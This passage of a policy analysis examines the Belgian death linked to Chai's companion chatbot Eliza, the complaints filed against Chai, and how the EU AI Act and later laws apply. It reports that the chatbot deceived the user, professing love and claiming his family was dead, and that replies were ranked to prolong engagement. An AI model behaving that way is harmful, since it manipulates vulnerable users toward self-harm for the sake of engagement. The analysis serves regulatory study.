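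The Singapore study also weakens the claim that companion apps are especially good at comforting people. Liao and colleagues counted protective behaviours too, including listening without judgement. With users who had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companion apps did this only 60% as often as the general chatbots. This suggests that someone looking for a sympathetic listener in a crisis would have done better with most general chatbots.

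Comfort and dependence can also come from the same feature. When Replika restricted erotic role-play in early 2023, some users who had come to depend on it suffered mental health crises, according to Vice. The company later restored the feature for some of them. Those users evidently valued the feature, but their distress also means a company cannot safely make a companion colder overnight once people are attached to it. This strengthens the case for studying attachment before release.

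## Belgian officials, complaints and the EU AI Act

Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, spoke with the family in the week before La Libre published its story. On the day it appeared, he called the case "a serious precedent that needs to be taken very seriously", The Brussels Times reported. He said the urgent task was to establish who is responsible for events of this kind. He added that people still had to learn to live with algorithms, but that no technology should let "content publishers" shirk their responsibility.

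Michel's quoted remarks do not name Chai, and the word "publishers" fits the company awkwardly. A publisher decides what to print, but Chai's app generated new text for each user, with a model from EleutherAI and personas that other users could build. That division of labour makes responsibility hard to assign, and Michel did not discuss it.

He also set up a working group to study the draft AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, and propose changes. According to La Libre's *A serious precedent that must be taken very seriously* (2023), he wanted to raise "the level of risk of certain AI applications", which would move them into a class with stricter duties under the Act.

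The final Act does not do this for companion chatbots, whatever the group proposed. Belgium held the presidency of the EU Council in the first half of 2024, and Michel spoke for the presidency when ministers gave the Act their final approval that May. This gave him a prominent part in the adoption but little chance to reopen the text, because negotiators had agreed on the substance the previous December.

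### The data protection complaint

On 15 April 2023, Dewitte and De Ketelaere complained to the Belgian data protection authority under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which already applied. They argued that the GDPR covered Chai, a Californian company, because it served people in Belgium and monitored their behaviour there. Chai had no office in the EU, so the Belgian authority could act without waiting for a regulator in another member state.

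Their main charge was that Chai had released the app without assessing its risks. The GDPR requires a written impact assessment when the use of personal data is likely to put people at high risk. Dewitte and De Ketelaere pointed to two recognised warning signs of such risk, vulnerable users and innovative technology. They also stressed that the risks covered by the law include physical and psychological harm as well as data leaks. In their view, psychologists, ethicists and lawyers should have taken part in the assessment, ideally with a sample of users.

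The evidence that Chai had carried out no assessment was indirect. Its privacy policy did not mention one, but the GDPR does not oblige companies to publish their assessments. According to Dewitte, Beauchamp acknowledged on Reddit that privacy was something the company had "not thought about", since it was a small team committed to building the best product. He was talking about privacy, not suicide, but a company that had not thought about privacy is unlikely to have carried out a formal assessment under a privacy law.

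They had better evidence on age checks. The app stores rated Chai for users over 17, yet Rialan had told an interviewer in 2022 that its audience was "mostly teenagers". The app did not verify age at sign-up. When a conversation turned sexual, it only asked users to confirm they were adults by switching on a setting. In one conversation included in the complaint, the user said they were 13 and the chatbot did not change its behaviour. This is a serious failing, but it is unrelated to the death, since the man who died was in his thirties.

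The privacy policy was vague. Dewitte and De Ketelaere counted 68 uses of words such as "may" and found no fixed period for keeping data. The policy did not mention that Chai processed the content of users' conversations, the most intimate data the app holds. Dewitte and De Ketelaere also recorded the traffic from one iPhone and found that the app sent outside firms details such as the phone's exact location, battery level and advertising identifier. They acknowledged that testing one phone in one place could miss other traffic.

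They asked the authority to restrict Chai's use of personal data, at least temporarily, and to fine the company. They also wanted it to seek a common European position, because Italy had already barred Replika on similar grounds and separate national bans seemed likely. Dewitte wrote that the Italian ban had led to no fundamental change in how Replika worked.

### The consumer safety complaint

The second complaint went to the Belgian economy ministry on 3 June 2023 and treated the chatbot as an unsafe product. Belgian law requires producers to market only products that are reasonably safe under foreseeable use. Lonely or unstable people can be expected to use an app that offers friendship, so this duty fits Pierre's case more directly than privacy law does.

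No safety standard for chatbots existed, so *Complaint regarding chatbots offered by Chai Research Corp* relies on a 2004 European Commission decision about notifying dangerous products and on the Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI. Those guidelines are voluntary, which left the ministry with a general duty and few criteria for judging compliance with it.

The complaint also accuses Chai of misleading consumers by presenting its bots as friends, not warning that they might produce false, sexual or violent messages, and not sufficiently stressing that users were talking to a computer. The missing warning is the better point, because Pierre knew that Eliza was a chatbot, but nothing in Chai's description of its bots would have told him that one might go along with a plan to die.

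The Washington Post reported that Belgian authorities opened their investigation into Chai in July 2024. This was 15 months after the first complaint and 13 months after the second. *Better alone than in bad company* (Dewitte, 2024) treats data protection by design as a way to address the risks of companion chatbots.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

None of the AI Act's rules applied when Pierre died. Its bans took effect in February 2025, and its duty to disclose that a chatbot is a machine took effect in August 2026. These rules matter for future cases like his. Joshua Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, has made the most detailed attempt to apply them to the Belgian case. In *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), he concludes that the Act is unlikely to prevent harm that builds up over long conversations with a chatbot.

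The Act's first prohibited practice, in Article 5(1)(a), has four parts:

1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. These have the objective or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person takes a decision that he or she would not otherwise have taken.
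4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

Krook accepts that on one reading Eliza would fall under this ban, because the chatbot manipulated a man over six weeks and he died. Krook thinks this reading would probably fail in practice, mostly because of the word "purposefully" and the need to prove causation.

The argument that Eliza used subliminal techniques is the least promising, since Pierre could read every message. Krook considers whether talk of heaven might have "primed" him for thoughts of death without his noticing, but concedes that researchers doubt such techniques work at all. Deception is easier to find, since Eliza sent messages professing love and stating that Pierre's wife and children were dead.

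Under the Act, the manipulation has to be purposeful. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, state that a provider need not intend the harm, and the Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 take the same view. Krook points out that Chai's direct aim was a friendly and engaging experience, and that the user's death did not serve its indirect aim of holding the user's attention. This is true, but it concerns whether Chai intended the harm, not whether the manipulation was purposeful.

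*Vague concepts in the EU AI Act will not protect citizens*, a commentary on the 2023 draft, uses existing research to set out a test for manipulation. The three conditions are that training rewarded the system for changing people's behaviour, that the system acts as if it were planning to do so, and that the people affected are unaware of it. Chai's published method meets the first condition, because the company rewarded replies that kept users talking. It probably meets the third too, since few users would guess that an app was ranking replies this way. Evidence of anything like planning is missing, and it is not publicly known whether this method chose Eliza's replies to Pierre. The Act does not adopt the test, so a court could reject it.

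Krook argues that someone would have to prove that the conversations caused Pierre's death, which is hard because he was already in despair. That would be true of a claim about Pierre himself, but the ban also covers harm that is "reasonably likely", so a regulator could act against a chatbot without establishing why Pierre died. The regulator would still have to show that the chatbot distorts people's decisions. Chai's randomised tests showed that its choice of replies changed how long people talked, though a court might decide this only shows that some replies made the product more enjoyable.

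Krook also reads the ban more narrowly than the final text does. He describes it as covering techniques with the "objective" of distorting behaviour, but the adopted wording adds "or the effect". He quotes the recitals from a 2023 parliamentary draft. However, he also notes that the Act ties intention to what a provider could reasonably foresee, which favours stricter enforcement. After the publicity about Eliza, makers of companion chatbots cannot easily call such harm unforeseeable.

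Krook cites the case of Molly Russell to show that a court could accept slow, cumulative harm. Russell, a 14-year-old British girl, died after Instagram and Pinterest had recommended more than 20,000 images and videos about depression and self-harm, and a coroner found that online content had contributed to her death. Krook calls this a precedent, which is too strong, because a British coroner's conclusion does not bind EU courts or settle liability. The case is more useful as evidence, because an official inquiry examined what the platforms had shown her and reached a finding. No comparable inquiry into Pierre's death is publicly known.

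The AI Act recognises harm that accumulates over time, but such harm is hard to detect. In a discussion paper, *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, Jitse Goutbeek (2026) of the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, notes that the conversations are private and personalised, may run for months, and leave regulators with no clear way to observe them. OpenAI has said that its safeguards work less well in long conversations. Krook's pessimism is therefore more justified about enforcement than about the ban itself, whose wording could cover a case like Pierre's.

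### Vulnerable users

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability and thereby distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It does not require a purposefully manipulative technique, so the main obstacle Krook identifies does not apply. But it protects only people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability, or a specific social or economic situation.

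Pierre does not clearly belong to any of these groups. He was an adult, and a teenager using the same app would have a much clearer claim. A long-term mental impairment can count as a disability, and he had been anxious for about two years, but no diagnosis is public and the emergency psychiatrist had seen no reason to treat him. He had a research job, and the Act's examples of a social or economic situation, which include extreme poverty and membership of a minority, are very different from isolation at home with a phone.

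The Belgian academics who wrote an open letter after the death objected to this approach. According to Krook, they argued that everyone is vulnerable to a realistic chatbot, because people react emotionally to such conversations even when they would rather not. This claim is psychologically plausible but would be hard to use as a legal test, since a ban on exploiting vulnerability needs some way to distinguish exploitation from ordinary appeal.

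### Disclosure and the high-risk class

Article 50 of the EU AI Act certainly applies to companion chatbots. It requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but this requirement would not have changed anything for Pierre.

Krook goes further and suggests that labels can deepen trust. He cites an experiment funded by Meta in which people who knew they were using an AI system trusted the application more. But other studies he cites found that people distrusted advice once they learned an algorithm had produced it. The safer conclusion is that a label does little to prevent attachment, since Replika users formed bonds with the product even though its own description called it an AI friend.

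The strict duties in the Act, including risk management, documentation and human oversight, fall on high-risk systems. The Act lists these by area of use, such as education, employment, policing and migration, and companion chatbots are not among them. Three other routes into stricter rules turn out to be narrow as well:

- **Emotion recognition** is on the list, but the Act defines it by biometric data such as a face or a voice. Krook concludes that guessing a user's mood from typed messages is unlikely to count.
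- **Medical devices** face separate and stricter rules, which depend on the purpose that the maker declares. Chai never marketed its app as a mental health service.
- **Powerful general-purpose models** carry extra duties, and the code of practice for them names harmful manipulation as a risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

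GPT-J, the model behind Eliza, was far below that threshold. It has about 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and EleutherAI trained it on 402 billion tokens, or fragments of text. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the product of those two figures. That gives about 1.4 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/700 of the threshold. Goutbeek argues more generally that emotional attachment does not depend on scale, since older and weaker models inspired it too.

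Dewitte had identified a related gap in the 2023 draft. Parliament wanted the makers of foundation models, the large models on which others build products, to assess risks in advance. That duty would have applied to a company like EleutherAI but not to the company that fine-tuned the model into a companion.

A high-risk classification would have required Chai to examine foreseeable dangers before release and keep records that a regulator could inspect, which is roughly what the two complaints accused it of neglecting. It would not have guaranteed a safe chatbot. The Commission can add high-risk uses only in areas the list already covers, so adding companion chatbots would probably take new legislation.

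### Citations of the case in later debates

The AI Act's manipulation ban became broader after Pierre's death. The Commission's original draft covered subliminal techniques, and Parliament's amendments of June 2023 added manipulative and deceptive ones. The case may have helped, but there were calls for stronger protection against manipulation by AI before it became public. Krook cites two articles that made this call, one from February 2022 and another from 21 March 2023, a week before La Libre's story.

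In 2024, the Australian legal scholar Henry Fraser used the case to argue that companion chatbots belong in the high-risk class. Fraser was writing for an Australian audience just after news broke of the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old American boy who had grown attached to a chatbot on Character.AI. Fraser cited the Belgian death as evidence that Setzer's was not the first, and also wanted regulators to have an "off switch", the power to take a harmful system off the market.

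Binding rules for companion chatbots followed in Australia, California and New York between August and November 2025. In *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026) attribute these rules to a series of tragedies that includes Pierre's death. They write that such cases do not establish causation in general but are "sentinel events", warnings that reveal how serious harm could plausibly come about. That is a fair use of the case, but it does not make Pierre's death the reason for any of these laws, which came more than two years later and after several American deaths and lawsuits.

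In Brussels, newer cases have partly displaced the Belgian case. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, and his adviser Francesco Vogelezang want "conversational liability", a duty on chatbot providers to prevent foreseeable harm and answer for it. In *Why Europe Needs Conversational Liability for AI Harms* (2026), they base their argument on the case of Adam Raine, an American teenager whose parents sued OpenAI after his death. The choice is understandable, because the Raine case has a court filing with detailed allegations, whereas Pierre's rests on a newspaper's account of unpublished logs.

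Lagodinsky and Vogelezang overstate the gap in European law when they write that harm caused by a chatbot now falls into a legal vacuum because the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. The EU's revised product liability rules, which apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and cover death and medically recognised psychological harm. A family would still have to show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Courts may ease that burden in technically complex cases, but Pierre's earlier troubles would remain an obstacle.

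Goutbeek also cites the Raine case as an example of harm, but the discussion paper starts from OpenAI's decision in January 2026 to introduce advertising on ChatGPT. It proposes three measures for the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law. One would restrict advertising in chatbots that people use for emotional support, on the theory that subscriptions give companies less reason to prolong conversations. Chai does not fit that theory well, because it sold subscriptions to people who had used up their free messages and so profited from users who could not stop.

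The other two proposals fit Pierre's situation more closely. Goutbeek wants a duty of care that depends on how people actually use a chatbot, which would cover a company that sells friendship but ends up providing something like therapy. He also wants an independent body to test and rate companion chatbots, modelled on Euro NCAP, which publishes crash-test ratings for cars. This body could run the long conversations that regulators cannot otherwise see.

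The Commission published its proposal for the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would replace the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices with a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty new obligations. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) summarises the proposal, which would ban manipulative design and regulate addictive features and AI agents that act for consumers. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome many of the proposal's ideas but question its scope and coherence.

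The text's effect on companion chatbots will depend heavily on whether "addictive features" come to include what a chatbot writes as well as the buttons and notifications around it. A rule about notifications would have made little difference to a man who was already typing to Eliza morning and evening. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and either could still change the text.
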